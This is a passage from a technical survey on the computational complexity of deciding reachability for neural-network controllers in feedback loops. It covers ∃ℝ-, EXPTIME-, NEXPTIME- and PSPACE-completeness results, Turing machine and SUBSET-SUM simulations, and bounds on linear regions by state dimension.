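When the initial state can be anywhere in a region and the plant is polynomial, the natural complexity class is ∃ℝ. It contains every problem that reduces in polynomial time to the *existential theory of the reals*, which is the problem of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not".

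∃ℝ contains NP, because a formula can restrict a real variable to two values by requiring "p = 0 or p = 1". John Canny proved in 1988 that PSPACE contains ∃ℝ. Schaefer and colleagues consider NP = ∃ℝ unlikely, but no one has ruled it out, and *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025) still calls the exact complexity of ∃ℝ wide open.

Bounded reachability with a polynomial plant and a unary horizon is in ∃ℝ. Like the linear program, the formula has a variable for every state and neuron at every step. It also includes the plant's polynomial equations. An "or" joins the "on" and "off" conditions of each neuron, so there is no need to guess an activation pattern, and another "or" covers the possible arrival steps. Substituting each step into the next would be a poor choice, since k steps of a quadratic plant can produce polynomials of degree 2^k.

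The problem is also ∃ℝ-hard, even for a single step and without any neurons. This follows by reduction from ETR-INV, which Wurm (2026) uses in a related proof in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. ETR-INV is the ∃ℝ-complete problem of deciding whether a set of constraints of the forms a + b = c and a · b = 1 has a solution with every variable between 1/2 and 2.

Such an instance becomes a reachability problem if the variables are part of the state and the sums are among the inequalities that define the start set. Each product constraint a · b = 1 gets an extra state variable r that starts at 0. The plant sets r to a · b, and the target requires every r to equal 1. Some start state reaches the target within one step if and only if the constraints have a solution. With an affine plant and no neurons, k-step reachability can be decided by solving k + 1 linear programs,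 so it is in P.

Even in a small instance, it may be impossible to write out a successful start state in digits as a certificate. Let x and y lie between 1/2 and 2, let the start set require y = 2x, and let the plant compute r = xy. The target r = 1 then means 2x² = 1, so the only successful start state is x = 1/√2 and y = √2. Both values are irrational, so no finite list of digits can describe them exactly. The equation 2x² = 1 is a short description of this state, but for large systems of equations, no one knows of a kind of short description that always exists and that an algorithm can always check quickly.

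Restricting the start set to a bounded region does not make the problem easier in the worst case, even if the region is very small. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) proves that the existential problem remains complete if every variable lies between −1 and 1 and the polynomial has degree at most 8. The version of ETR-INV in Wurm's proof confines each variable to its own interval, whose width can shrink like any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of variables. The reduction to one step of a quadratic plant also works for this version.

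### Unknown weights and unknown probabilities

Products of unknowns also arise in systems that are linear once every parameter is known, because an uncertain weight multiplies another unknown. An additive disturbance doesn't create such products, and it leaves the problem in NP.

Wurm studies this case for single networks, motivated by faults in the memory that stores the weights. The problem is to decide whether some weights within given intervals and some permitted input produce an unsafe output. This is ∃ℝ-complete even if every neuron outputs its weighted sum without applying a ReLU. With exact weights, such a network computes an affine function, so linear programming solves the problem.

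The proof again encodes ETR-INV. A weight applied to the constant input 1 produces a variable a, and a second weight b applied to a produces a · b, which the output condition requires to equal 1. The weight b must also be applied to the constant input, so that the output condition can compare it with the variable it represents. The proof therefore needs some weights to appear in two places, and Wurm leaves open the case where every uncertain weight appears only once. A feedback loop reuses its weights at every step, so this open case would not cover a loop that runs for more than one step.

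The problem remains hard even if the width of the intervals shrinks like any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. Many existing verification tools translate a network into a mixed-integer linear program, but Wurm points out that no such translation of polynomial size can exist for this problem with uncertain weights unless NP = ∃ℝ.

A similar result holds for Markov chains, systems that move at random from state to state with given probabilities. If some of the probabilities depend on unknown parameters, the probability of following a path is a product of unknowns. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) considers whether some choice of parameters makes the probability of reaching a target at least, or at most, a given value. This problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals if the number of parameters can grow, and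 in P if it is fixed.

The positive result for few parameters reflects the general fact that the existential theory of the reals is decidable in polynomial time when the number of real variables is fixed. This does not immediately make reachability over many steps easy for polynomial plants with few state variables. If the formula includes the variables of every step, their number grows with k, and eliminating them can make the degree of the polynomials grow exponentially.

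## Binary horizon: exponentially many steps from a short input

A controller that acts a thousand times per second takes 86.4 million steps in a day, a number that can be written with only 27 binary digits. Writing the horizon in binary instead of unary raises the complexity of k-step reachability by one exponential, from P to EXPTIME for a point start and from NP to NEXPTIME for a region start. If the loop rounds its state to n bits after every step, both problems are only PSPACE-complete.

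| Start | Unary horizon, exact arithmetic | Binary horizon, exact arithmetic | Binary horizon, state rounded to n bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Region | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

With a binary horizon and exact arithmetic, polynomial-time algorithms are therefore provably impossible, and for a region start so are certificates of polynomial length.

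### The upper bounds

When the system starts from a single point, an algorithm can simulate the loop for k steps. The number of digits in the state grows at most linearly with each step, so the total work is polynomial in k and therefore at most exponential in the length of the input. For example, under the rule x(t+1) = (3/10)x(t), the denominators of the first 2^20 states have about 1.8 trillion bits in total. This simulation does not fit into polynomial memory, because a single state can have exponentially many digits.

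For a region start, the algorithm guesses an arrival step and an activation pattern and solves the same linear program as for a unary horizon, only larger. With 2^20 steps, three state variables and 50 neurons, the pattern has 52 million bits and the program has about 108 million variables. Solving the program takes time polynomial in its size, so the problem is in NEXPTIME. Trying every pattern instead of guessing one would take doubly exponential time.

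### Iterating a program of max and plus operations

*On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves a lower bound that carries over to point-start reachability. The bound concerns short programs in which each command sets a variable to the largest of several sums of variables and constants. Given starting values and a number m, the problem is to decide whether one variable is at least as large as another after m runs of the program. This is P-complete if m is in unary and EXPTIME-complete if m is in binary.

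A ReLU network can execute such a program because max(x, y) = y + max(0, x − y). Consider two variables that change simultaneously according to

x₁ ← max(x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₂),  x₂ ← x₁ + x₁.

The first rule is the same as x₁ ← 2x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), so the loop needs only one neuron. From (0, 1), the state moves to (2, 0), (2, 4), (8, 4) and then (12, 16).

For a longer program, the network executes the commands in successive layers. It also carries the other variables forward, using one neuron per variable if all values are non-negative. A clock variable counts the runs, and the target is the set of states where the clock equals m and the first of the two compared variables is at least as large as the second. Point-start reachability with a binary horizon is therefore EXPTIME-complete.

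### Value iteration as a feedback loop

Balaji and colleagues were interested in these programs because of Markov decision processes. In such a process, an agent chooses an action in each state, collects a reward, and moves to a random next state with probabilities that depend on the action. Value iteration computes the highest expected reward v_n(s) that the agent can collect in n steps from state s:

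v_n(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v_(n−1)(s′) ],

where R is the reward, P gives the probabilities, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 for later rewards. The iteration starts with all values at zero.

Value iteration for a Markov decision process is already a ReLU feedback loop with a point start. Its state is the list of values, and each step consists of weighted sums and maxima. Whether an action is optimal with H steps remaining depends on linear inequalities between the values after H − 1 steps, so it is a reachability question. Balaji and colleagues prove that this question is EXPTIME-complete when H is written in binary, which had been open since a 1987 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis.

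The proof works for any discount factor γ. If γ is less than 1, each step of value iteration multiplies the largest difference between two lists of values by at most γ, so the loop converges to the same limit from every start. Exact reachability remains EXPTIME-hard despite this stability, because two actions can have almost equal values, and comparing them then depends on digits far after the decimal point.

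### Where the Turing machine's tape goes

EXPTIME-hardness proofs usually simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A machine that runs for exponential time can use exponentially many tape cells, but one step of the loop has only polynomially many neurons. Balaji and colleagues therefore store the tape in the digits of a few very large integers. Their proof first builds, in two stages, a program that uses max, plus and minus.

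1. **From the machine to counters.** The first program works with integer counters. Its instructions add two counters, subtract one from another, or compare two and jump to another line. Two of the counters hold the tape to the left and right of the machine's head, with three binary digits per cell.
2. **From counters to max, plus and minus.** The second program has no jumps and executes every command on every run, so it must cancel the effect of all commands except the current one. For each counter x it stores a second variable Q = p·x, where p is the current line number. The expression max(0, x + min(Q − jx, jx − Q)) equals x if p = j. If p is any other line number, Q differs from jx by at least x, and the expression is 0. The command for line j uses this expression in place of x.

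For example, if x = 5 and p = 3, then Q is 15. The expression for line 3 gives 5 + min(0, 0) = 5, and the expression for line 2 gives max(0, 5 + min(5, −5)) = 0.

Comparisons work in a similar way. The expression max(0, x + min(0, y − w)) equals x if y ≥ w, and 0 if w exceeds y by at least x. Balaji and colleagues multiply the compared counters by constants so that they always differ by enough.

A third stage removes subtraction, which the later translation into probabilities requires. ReLU networks can skip it because their weights can be negative.

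The program depends on the Turing machine but not on the machine's input, which affects only the starting values and the number of runs. If the machine decides an EXPTIME-complete problem, the result is a single fixed loop whose point-start reachability problem is EXPTIME-complete.

### A region start and a nondeterministic machine

Bazille and colleagues explain why starting from a region makes such simulations difficult. The usual proofs represent each configuration of a Turing machine by a point, but almost all points of a region represent no configuration. These invalid points never occur when the system starts from a single point, but when it starts from a region, some of them might reach the target by accident.

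Adding one variable solves this problem for ReLU feedback loops. The proof below does not come from a published paper, so it includes every step. It constructs a fixed loop that simulates a nondeterministic Turing machine, which chooses between two moves at each step and accepts its input if some sequence of choices leads to an accepting state. The loop's start state contains these choices.

**Storing bits in a number.** Represent a sequence of bits b₁, b₂, b₃, … by the number

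x = 2b₁/3 + 2b₂/9 + 2b₃/27 + … .

This number is between 0 and 1/3 if the first bit is 0 and between 2/3 and 1 if the first bit is 1. Two neurons are enough to read the first bit:

D(x) = 3 max(0, x − 1/3) − 3 max(0, x − 2/3).

The expression 3x − 2D(x) deletes the first bit, and (x + 2b)/3 adds a new bit b at the front.

**Simulating the machine.** Suppose the machine's tape alphabet is {0, 1}, with 0 also serving as the blank symbol. One variable stores the tape to the left of the head, another the tape from the head to the right, and a third the number of the current state. There is one instruction for each combination of machine state, tape bit and choice bit. For each instruction, the network computes an indicator, which is 1 if the instruction applies and 0 otherwise, and the value y that the instruction would give a tape variable. Since y is between 0 and 1, max(0, y − 1 + indicator)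 equals y for the instruction that applies and 0 for all others. Summing over all instructions gives the new value of the tape variable. The machine has finitely many instructions, so the network has a fixed size, and three hidden layers are enough.

A fourth variable, g, stores the sequence of choices. At each step, the network uses D(g) as the choice bit and replaces g with 3g − 2D(g). The start set allows every g from 0 to 1 and fixes all other variables, so it is a line segment.

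**Excluding invalid starts.** If g is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, D(g) is not a bit, and the simulation no longer means anything. A fifth variable p starts at 0 and grows by

E(g) = max(0, g − 1/3) − 2 max(0, g − 1/2) + max(0, g − 2/3)

at each step. E(g) is positive if g is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, and zero otherwise. The target requires an accepting machine state and p = 0.

The table follows g and p for a valid start, which encodes the choices 1, 0, 1, and for an invalid one.

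| Step | Valid start: g | Bit read | p afterwards | Invalid start: g | Value read | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20/27 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1/15 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1/15 |

If the machine has an accepting computation, its choices define a value of g that never falls between 1/3 and 2/3 while the network reads them, so the loop reaches the target. Conversely, if a trajectory reaches the target, then p was zero throughout, because p never decreases. Every value that the network read was therefore a valid bit, and the tape variables followed an accepting computation of the machine. After an invalid reading, the machine variables may take arbitrary values, but they do not affect g or p and cannot bring p back to zero.

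Let the machine decide a NEXPTIME-complete problem, and let k be its exponential time limit, which has polynomially many binary digits. Only the horizon and the start segment, which contains the input on the tape, change with the input, while the loop and the target stay fixed. Region-start reachability with a binary horizon is therefore NEXPTIME-complete, even for one fixed loop with five state variables.

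Bazille and colleagues left the binary case open for continuous piecewise affine maps from a unit cube to itself. The loop above becomes such a map if we rescale the number that represents the machine state and clip all variables to [0, 1]. The result therefore also holds for their maps in five or more dimensions, but the argument does not cover dimensions two to four.

The proof depends on the exact condition p = 0. A start state just inside the forbidden interval produces an arbitrarily small penalty, so a target that allows small values of p would need a different argument.

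### Comparison with hybrid automata

Hybrid automata have similar complexity. A hybrid automaton has finitely many modes, called locations. In each location, real variables change continuously at given rates, and the automaton can jump to another location when its variables satisfy certain conditions. It is *rectangular* if every condition restricts a single variable, or its rate, to an interval.

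In a hybrid automaton, a time limit does not directly limit the number of jumps, because jumps can follow each other arbitrarily quickly. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen et al., 2011) shows that reachability within a time limit is decidable for rectangular automata whose rates are never negative. It becomes undecidable if rates of both signs are allowed, or if jump conditions can compare two variables. In ReLU feedback loops, k bounds the number of steps directly, so reachability is decidable even though the weights can have either sign.

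In *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata*, Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2012) then prove that the decidable case is NEXPTIME-complete. For the upper bound, they shorten long runs. If a run repeats a cycle of locations, they can often delete the repetition and add its waiting times to the earlier visits. Variables that reset to zero between the visits make this difficult, so they first divide the run into suitable pieces. The shortened run has at most exponentially many jumps. An algorithm can guess these jumps and find the waiting times by linear programming, much as an algorithm for a ReLU loop guesses activation patterns.

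The lower-bound proof also encodes a Turing machine's tape in the binary digits of a few variables. The automaton doubles or halves a variable by letting it grow at different rates, and it simulates one step of the machine in at most seven time units.

All variables of the automaton start at zero, so the problem is NEXPTIME-hard even from a single start state. The free choice of jumps replaces the choice of start state. A ReLU feedback loop has no such jumps, but disturbances can provide the choices. Suppose a disturbance w between 0 and 1 enters a state variable at each step. The next step uses w as the choice bit and adds min(w, 1 − w), which is zero only when w is 0 or 1, to the penalty p. Reachability from a single start state with disturbances is therefore also NEXPTIME-complete with a binary horizon.

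### Loops without ReLUs

Without ReLUs, an algorithm can skip most of the steps. Suppose the loop is x(t+1) = A x(t), where A is a matrix. (A constant term needs only one more variable, which always equals 1.) To find x(k), one can compute A², A⁴, A⁸ and so on by repeated squaring, multiply the powers that correspond to the 1s in the binary form of k, and apply the result to x(0). For a matrix with three rows and k = 2^20, this takes 20 squarings, or 900 additions and multiplications.

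The numbers still have millions of digits, but the list of operations is short. Multiplying A and x(0) by common denominators turns this list into a straight-line program over the integers. Finding the sign of an entry of x(k) is then a case of PosSLP, the sign problem for straight-line programs from the previous section. PosSLP is in the counting hierarchy, which is contained in PSPACE, so this problem is in PSPACE.

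Reachability for these linear loops is also in PSPACE. If the start is a single point, the algorithm guesses the arrival step t, which has at most as many binary digits as k, and tests each inequality of the target with PosSLP. If the start is a region, the algorithm also guesses which inequalities hold with equality at a corner of the solution set. The corner's coordinates are quotients of determinants, which short straight-line programs can compute.

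PosSLP may be much easier than these upper bounds suggest. Bläser, Dörfler and Jindal report in *PosSLP and Sum of Squares* (2024) that nobody has proved a significant unconditional hardness result for it. They cite a proof that a fast randomised algorithm for PosSLP would imply one for every problem in NP, but the proof assumes an unproven conjecture about polynomials. A randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the result of a straight-line program is exactly zero. So, as far as anyone knows, it is easier to tell whether a linear loop is at a particular point after k steps than to tell which side of a boundary it is on.

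Repeated squaring does not work the same way for ReLU loops, because each linear region has its own matrix and the number of regions can double with every step.

Another method for matrix powers represents each integer by its remainders on division by many small primes, so that a computer never has to store all the digits at once. With the primes 3, 5 and 7, 52 has remainders (1, 2, 3) and 17 has remainders (2, 2, 3). Adding the remainders modulo each prime gives (0, 4, 6), the remainders of 69. The method fails here because every max operation has to compare two numbers, and the remainders do not directly show that 52 is larger than 17. Balaji and colleagues note that no one knows how to compute a maximum directly and efficiently in this representation. Their EXPTIME-completeness result implies that no method can solve the problem in polynomial memory unless PSPACE = EXPTIME.

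### Rounding after every step

Real controllers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so they cannot hold an exponentially long tape in one variable. Bazille and colleagues model this by rounding every state variable down to a multiple of 2^(−n) after each step. Reachability is then PSPACE-complete for continuous piecewise affine maps on the unit cube in every dimension from two up, whether the system starts from a single point or anywhere in a region. Here n is written in unary, so 32 bits of precision add 32 symbols to the input.

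The problem is in PSPACE because there are at most 2^(nd) rounded states. With three variables of 32 bits each, there are 2^96 states, or about 8 × 10^28, but each takes only 96 bits to store. An algorithm can guess a trajectory one step at a time, storing only the current state and a step counter. By Savitch's theorem, removing the guesses at most squares the memory needed.

This argument does not need a bound on the horizon. If a trajectory reaches the target, some trajectory reaches it without repeating a rounded state. Reachability without a time limit is therefore decidable here, although it is undecidable in exact arithmetic. Adding a binary horizon does not change the complexity class.

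For the lower bound, Bazille and colleagues simulate a Turing machine that uses no more tape than its input occupies. One variable stores the tape to the left of the head, and the other stores the machine's state, the current symbol and the tape to the right. The encoding leaves gaps between the points that represent different symbols, so a continuous map can apply a different rule to each symbol. Because the tape has a fixed length, one can choose n large enough that rounding never deletes a symbol.

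Rounding therefore makes the problem easier in theory, but it does not make long simulations fast. A trajectory may pass through exponentially many states before it reaches the target, and no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE.

Finite precision removes most of the choices in the nondeterministic simulation above. Each choice uses one base-3 digit of g, or about 1.6 bits, so a 32-bit variable can hold only about 20 choices. With exact arithmetic, changing g by 2/3^k can change the choice at the k-th step.

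Bazille and colleagues did not know the complexity of a related model, in which each step can deviate from the exact result by a small amount in any direction. In *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, Blanc (2026) studies *polynomially robust* systems. A system is polynomially robust if there is a polynomial q such that, for points with descriptions of length n, errors of up to 2^(−q(n)) at each step never change which points are reachable. Earlier work had shown that reachability is in PSPACE for such systems if the map is computable in polynomial time, sends a closed box to itself and stretches small distances by at most a bounded factor. ReLU feedback loops that stay within a closed box have these properties. Blanc proves that the problem is also PSPACE-hard for robust systems, so robustness lowers the upper bound to PSPACE but does not make reachability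 easy.

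## State dimension: what a low dimension makes easy

The 3-SAT reduction for a single step uses one state variable for each variable of the formula, so its hard instances have high-dimensional states. Many controlled systems have only a few state variables. A pendulum has two, its angle and its angular velocity. With a unary horizon, k-step reachability is in P for loops with one state variable and a fixed number of hidden layers, but it is already NP-complete with two state variables. If the horizon is also fixed, there is a polynomial-time algorithm for every fixed dimension, but the degree of the polynomial rises with the dimension.

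### One state variable

Let F be the function that one step of the loop computes, so that x(t+1) = F(x(t)). For d = 1, the start set is an interval and F is continuous. A continuous function maps an interval to an interval, so the states reachable after exactly t steps form an interval I(t), given by its two endpoints.

Computing I(t+1) requires the smallest and largest values of F on I(t). F is affine between its breakpoints, the points where some neuron switches on or off, so on a bounded interval it takes its extreme values at the endpoints or at breakpoints inside the interval. On an unbounded interval, one also checks the slopes of the outermost pieces. The target is also an interval, and the loop can reach it at step t if and only if I(t) overlaps it.

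The loop x(t+1) = 2x(t) − 4 max(0, x(t) − 1/2) has a single breakpoint at 1/2. The following calculation uses the interval from 0.3 to 0.4 as the start set.

| Step t | I(t) | F at the end points | F at the breakpoint, if inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.3, 0.4] | 0.6 and 0.8 | – |
| 1 | [0.6, 0.8] | 0.8 and 0.4 | – |
| 2 | [0.4, 0.8] | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | [0.4, 1] | 0.8 and 0 | 1 |
| 4 | [0, 1] | 0 and 0 | 1 |

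The loop first reaches the target x ≥ 0.9 at step 3. We can find a successful start state by working backwards from a target point in I(3), such as 1. The state 1 comes from 1/2, which comes from 3/4, which comes from 3/8 = 0.375. At each step back, we solve a linear equation on each piece of F and keep a solution that lies in the previous interval.

The running time depends on the number of pieces of F. A single hidden layer with n neurons produces at most n breakpoints. On each piece, the inputs to the next layer are affine functions of x, so each neuron of that layer switches at most once there. With L hidden layers of width n, F therefore has at most (n+1)^L pieces, which is polynomial in n for fixed L. The end points of I(t) also have short representations, because each lies on a trajectory that began at an end point of the start set or at a breakpoint, and the number of digits grows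 only linearly along a trajectory. So the problem is in P for fixed L and a unary horizon. Froese and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard if the depth may grow.

The argument still holds with disturbances, because the values of a continuous function of x and w form an interval when x and w each range over an interval. The NP-hardness of reachability with disturbances requires a higher-dimensional state.

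The stricter requirement that every start state reach the target in time is also easy to check. Before each step, the check removes the target from the set of current states, leaving only trajectories that have not yet reached it. Removing one interval from a collection of disjoint intervals splits at most one of them in two, and F maps each remaining interval to an interval. After t steps there are at most t+1 intervals, and the requirement holds if and only if no states remain after removing the target at step k. In two dimensions, checking this requirement is coNP-complete.

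When the horizon is written in binary, the method gives an EXPTIME algorithm for a region of starting states, while the general problem is NEXPTIME-complete. The method does not settle the unbounded-horizon problem, and Bazille and colleagues describe reachability for one-dimensional piecewise affine maps as open.

### The tent map

Between 0 and 1, each step of the example loop applies the *tent map*, T, whose graph rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. T stretches each half of the interval over the whole interval, so each further step doubles the number of linear regions. After 30 steps there are 2^30 regions (about 1.07 billion), each about a billionth wide. Solving one linear program per region, at a thousand per second, would take about 12 days.

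The reachable set is still [0, 1] after every step. The interval method computes it with three evaluations of T per step, or 90 in total.

Working backward to list every start state that leads to a state at or above 3/4 at step 30 takes exponential time, because these start states form 2^29 separate intervals, one under each peak of the graph. Deciding whether any such start state exists is easy, because the forward calculation does not record which start state led to which current state. A large number of regions therefore makes enumeration slow but does not by itself make the reachability question hard.

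A second state variable can keep that record. Suppose the loop applies T to x and leaves y unchanged, and the start set is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). After 30 steps, the reachable set is the graph of the tent map applied 30 times, a zigzag of 2^30 line segments. It is still connected, but a few numbers no longer describe it the way two end points describe an interval. This zigzag is regular enough to handle by other means, so it does not prove that reachability is hard in two dimensions. That proof uses a problem about sums.

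### Two state variables and SUBSET-SUM

SUBSET-SUM is the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers A₁, …, Aₙ add up to a target B. It is NP-complete, but the hard instances need numbers with many digits, because a table of all reachable sums solves the problem in about nB steps.

Bazille and colleagues reduce SUBSET-SUM to bounded reachability for a continuous piecewise affine map of two variables, a and b. Variable a stores the index of the next number and the running sum. Variable b stores the choices as base-5 digits, where 4 means "take this number" and 1 means "leave it". Each step reads one digit, updates the sum and moves to the next number.

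For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 with target sum 8, the encoding is a = i/8 + σ/256. The solution uses 3 and 5 but not 6, so the digits of b are 4, 4, 1, followed by a final 1 as an end mark, which gives b = 606/625. The start set contains all points with a between 0 and 1/16 and b between 0 and 1. The first step sets a to 1/8, which means i = 1 and σ = 0, and keeps b unchanged.

| After step | a | b | Next number | Running sum | Unread digits |
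|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32/256 | 606/625 | 3 | 0 | 4, 4, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 67/256 | 106/625 | 5 | 3 | 4, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 104/256 | 6/625 | 6 | 8 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 136/256 | 1/625 | none | 8 | 1 |

The target is the small rectangle with a between 135.5/256 and 136/256 and b between 1/625 and 2/625. In general the loop needs n+1 steps. (The published theorem allows only n, which leaves out the step that sets a.)

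**Points that encode nothing.** Most values of b between 0 and 1 contain the digits 0, 2 or 3, which stand for no choice. The map must be defined at these points too, and continuity restricts its values there. As b runs through the values whose current digit is 1, the remainder left after removing that digit rises from zero to its maximum. At the first value with digit 4, the remainder must be zero again. In between, the remainder must fall to zero and the amount added to the sum must rise from 0 to Aᵢ. Bazille and colleagues use digit 2 for the first change and digit 3 for the second.

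| Digit read | Added to the sum | Unread digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | all become 0 |
| 1 | nothing | unchanged |
| 2 | nothing | every digit j becomes 4 − j |
| 3 | a fraction of Aᵢ | all become 0 |
| 4 | Aᵢ | unchanged |

Digit 3 is the risky case because fractions could produce the right sum by accident. For example, starting from b = 0.388, the loop skips the number 3, takes 5, and then reads a digit 3, which adds exactly half of 6. The running sum is 5 + 3 = 8, and a ends at 136/256, as it would for a real solution. But b ends at 0, and the target requires b to be at least 1/625.

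Every trajectory that reads a 0 or a 3 likewise misses the target, because from then on b is 0 and so is every later digit. Digit 2 does not have this effect, so some invalid points reach the target. For example, from the start value b = 613/625, with digits 4, 4, 2, 3, the loop takes 3 and 5, leaves 6 and ends at b = 2/625, inside the target. This is harmless because reading 2 as "leave" yields a correct solution.

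Any trajectory that ends in the target has therefore read only the digits 1, 2 and 4. Each of these steps added either nothing or a whole number Aᵢ, and the added numbers sum to B. Bazille and colleagues cap the running sum at B + 1, which is outside the target, to keep large sums from overflowing into the index.

**A ReLU version.** Bazille and colleagues describe their map by listing its pieces. A small ReLU network can compute a slightly simpler map, in which the encoding of a leaves enough room for the sum of all the numbers, so that no cap is necessary. Two hidden layers are enough:

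- In the first layer, each number Aᵢ has eight neurons. Four of them read a and form an indicator, which is 1 if i is the current index and 0 if another index is current. The indicator can change continuously because the running sum fills at most half of the space between two index values. The other four read b and have their breakpoints at 1, 2, 3 and 4 times 5^(−i). Weighted sums of their outputs give the new remainder r and the fraction h of Aᵢ to add.
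- In the second layer, each number has two neurons, max(0, r − 1 + indicator) and Aᵢ · max(0, h − 1 + indicator). As in the Turing machine simulation, only the values for the current index get through.

The plant adds up these outputs and advances the index. If the start set fixes a at its value for i = 1 and σ = 0, the loop decides the instance in n steps with 10n neurons. With a unary horizon, k-step reachability is therefore NP-complete for d = 2 and L = 2.

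Like the Turing machine simulation, the proof needs more precision than most controllers have. For 40 numbers, b takes about 95 bits.

### Counting linear regions

When the horizon and the number of layers are small, a low dimension limits the number of activation patterns that can actually occur. With one hidden layer of width n, each neuron switches on a hyperplane, which is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can produce in d dimensions. If one adds the n-th hyperplane last, the others cut it into at most R(n−1, d−1) parts, and each part splits one existing region in two. Therefore

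R(n, d) = R(n−1, d) + R(n−1, d−1).

The solution is the sum of the binomial coefficients "n choose j" for j from 0 to d. This sum is at most (n+1)^d, so the number of regions is of order n^d.

On each region, the inputs to the next layer's neurons are affine functions of the start state, so the n neurons again produce at most n hyperplanes and cut the region into at most R(n, d) parts. The plant's equation is affine, so it creates no new boundaries. Over the whole unrolled depth, there are therefore at most R(n, d)^(kL) regions, which is of order n^(kLd).

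For a loop with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, the bounds are as follows.

| State dimension d | Regions after 1 step, at most | Regions after 10 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| 2 | 1,276 | 1.1 × 10^31 |
| 3 | 20,876 | 1.6 × 10^43 |
| 6 | 18.3 million | 4 × 10^72 |
| no limit | 2^50, about 10^15 | 2^500, about 3 × 10^150 |

These are upper limits, and a particular controller may have far fewer regions. The example loop, with d = n = L = 1, reaches its limit of 2^k regions. In one dimension, the number of regions is also a poor measure of the computation needed, since the interval method needs at most 520 evaluations for ten steps of the 50-neuron loop.

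Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists the regions of a single network layer by layer. Applied to the unrolled loop, it works like this:

1. Start with one region, the whole state space.
2. For each region on the list, write the weighted sums of the next layer as affine functions of x(0), and list the cells into which their hyperplanes divide the space. This takes time of order n^d.
3. Intersect the region with each cell. Use linear programming to discard the intersections that have no interior, and store the inequalities and the new affine map for the others.
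4. At the end of each step of the loop, use one more linear program per region to check whether it contains a start state that is now in the target.

The algorithm can discard regions without interior, because each of their points also lies on the boundary of a region it keeps. The total time is n^(kLd) times a polynomial in the input length, so k-step reachability is in XP for the combined parameter kLd.

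Disturbances increase the exponent. If e new disturbance variables enter at every step, the state after k steps depends on d + ke unknown numbers instead of d, and the bound becomes n^(kL(d+ke)). For e ≥ 1, the exponent grows with the square of the horizon.

For d = 1 and fixed L, the interval method runs in time polynomial in k, which is much better than having k in the exponent. For d = 2, no algorithm can do this unless P = NP, because the SUBSET-SUM loop has d = L = 2 and a horizon that grows with the instance.

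### Why the dimension stays in the exponent

For a single step with d state variables and one hidden layer of n neurons, enumeration takes time of order n^d times a polynomial. With 1,000 neurons, n^d is 10^9 for three state variables and 10^18 for six. A fixed-parameter algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n.

In the September 2026 version of their paper, Froese and colleagues show that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist. They prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has a positive output anywhere is W[1]-hard with the input dimension d as the parameter, even for one hidden layer. They also derive a lower bound on the running time from the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, an unproven assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(o(v)), where o(v) is any function that grows more slowly than v. If the hypothesis is true,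 no algorithm decides positivity in time g(d) · s^(o(d)), where s is the input length and g is any function. This would rule out an exponent such as √d and make enumeration optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. Froese and colleagues leave open whether that factor can be less than 1, as in a running time of n^(d/2).

The proof reduces from MULTICOLORED CLIQUE. Given a graph whose nodes have r different colours, the problem is to find one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are adjacent. This is W[1]-hard with r as the parameter. The network has one input variable for each colour, so d = r however large the graph is.

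Every node receives a whole number as its label, and setting the variable of a colour to a label selects that node. The labels form a *Sidon set*, a set of numbers in which all sums of two members are different. One such set is 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 do not qualify because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. The network adds up functions of two kinds, each with values between 0 and 1:

- For each colour c, a *node function* of x_c has a narrow peak of height 1 at every label of that colour. It is zero at a distance of 1/8 or more from these labels.
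- For each pair of colours, an *edge function* depends only on the sum of their two variables. It has a peak of height 1 at the sum of the labels of every connected pair of nodes, and it is zero at a distance of 1/4 or more from these sums.

Three neurons form one peak. For a node with label w, the peak is

max(0, 8(x − w) + 1) − 2 max(0, 8(x − w)) + max(0, 8(x − w) − 1).

There are r node functions and r(r−1)/2 edge functions, so the output y is at most M = r + r(r−1)/2. If the graph contains the required clique, the labels of its nodes give y = M. Conversely, suppose some input gives y > M − 1. Then every function is positive, since a single zero would make y at most M − 1. Each variable is therefore less than 1/8 from a label, and the sum of two variables is less than 1/4 from the sum of their labels. Different pairs of labels have different sums, so the edge function for two variables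 can be positive only if the two selected nodes are connected. The selected nodes therefore form a clique.

A small example has three colours with two nodes each: red nodes 1 and 2, green nodes 4 and 8, and blue nodes 13 and 21. The edges are 2–4, 2–13, 4–13, 1–8 and 8–21. The network has 33 neurons, three for each of the six nodes and five edges, and M is 6.

| Input (red, green, blue) | Node functions | Edge functions | Output y |
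|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 13) | 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 6 |
| (1, 8, 21) | 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 | 5 |
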